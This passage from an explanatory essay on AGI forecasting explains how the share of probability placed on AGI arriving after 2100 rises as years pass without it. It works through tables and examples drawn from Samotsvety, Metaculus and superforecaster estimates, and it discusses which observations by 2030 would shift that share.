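As years pass without AGI, the share beyond 2100 can rise even with no other evidence. The invented forecaster from the first section put 50% on AGI by the end of 2040 and 20% on "after 2100 or never". If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2040, the first 50% is ruled out, and the 20% doubles to 40% because it is now 20 of the remaining 50 points.

| No AGI by the end of | Points left | Share after 2100 or never |
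|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | 20% |
| 2029 | 90 | 22% |
| 2035 | 68 | 29% |
| 2040 | 50 | 40% |
| 2060 | 40 | 50% |
| 2080 | 30 | 67% |

The share rises slowly at first because this person gave AGI little chance of arriving before 2030. The same is true of most real forecasts. Samotsvety's average date for a 10% chance of AGI was 2026, so if no AI has passed the group's test by the end of that year, the 19% it put after 2100 should rise only to about 21%. The 2022 superforecasters gave AGI a 1% chance by 2030, so the past four years should have barely changed their share after 2100.

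The passage of time also explains part of a recent change in Metaculus forecasts. Over the year to February 2026, the dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI each moved two years later, to 2029 and 2033. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, each year without it moves every percentile one year later, which would account for about half of the change. The rest could reflect slower progress than people expected, a different set of forecasters, or slow progress in robotics, which 80,000 Hours says is lagging behind and which Metaculus includes in its definition of AGI.

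### What would change the tail sooner

The tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%. A yes would reduce the share after 2100 to zero. A no, which both groups thought more likely, would hardly change either forecast, raising the superforecasters' share after 2100 from 25.2% to 25.5% and the AI experts' from 13% to about 14%.

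A better question is one that forecasters who put a lot of probability after 2100 would answer differently from those who put little there. The Forecasting Research Institute has looked for such questions in a related dispute. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, it brought together 22 people who disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe this century. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The two groups searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Researchers could do the same for the share after 2100.

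The forecaster in an earlier example put 50% on current methods being enough for AGI and 50% on AGI needing new ideas. That put 24% of the probability after 2100, almost all of it from the case where AGI needs new ideas. Now suppose the forecaster thinks AI has a 60% chance of running a messy, year-long project without help by 2030 if current methods are enough, and a 20% chance if they aren't.

If AI manages the project, the chance that AGI needs new ideas falls from 50% to 25%, and the share after 2100 falls to about 12%. If it doesn't, the chance rises to 67% and the share to about 32%. These figures ignore the years that pass in the meantime. A second, equally informative success would cut the share to about 5% and move the 90% date to before 2100.

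Other observations could shrink the share beyond 2100, such as AI continuing to improve quickly after growth in computing power slows, or companies handing whole jobs to AI instead of separate tasks. A forecaster who assigns that share mostly because a ban might delay AGI should lower it if several governments come to depend on advanced AI and stop discussing limits.

The probability that AGI arrives after 2100 should rise if computing power keeps increasing but AI stops getting better at long, messy tasks, because that would suggest AGI requires an idea researchers don't yet have. Slow progress during a chip shortage would be weaker evidence, since the same methods might work once there were enough chips. A treaty limiting AI development, with inspections, would also be a reason to raise the probability if the US and China both obeyed it for several years.

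A war over Taiwan would mostly affect the probability of early dates. In January 2023, Samotsvety thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without a blockade or invasion. But if a war delayed AI by ten years, only the probability that a forecaster had put on the 2090s would move past 2100. For the invented forecaster, that is five percentage points.
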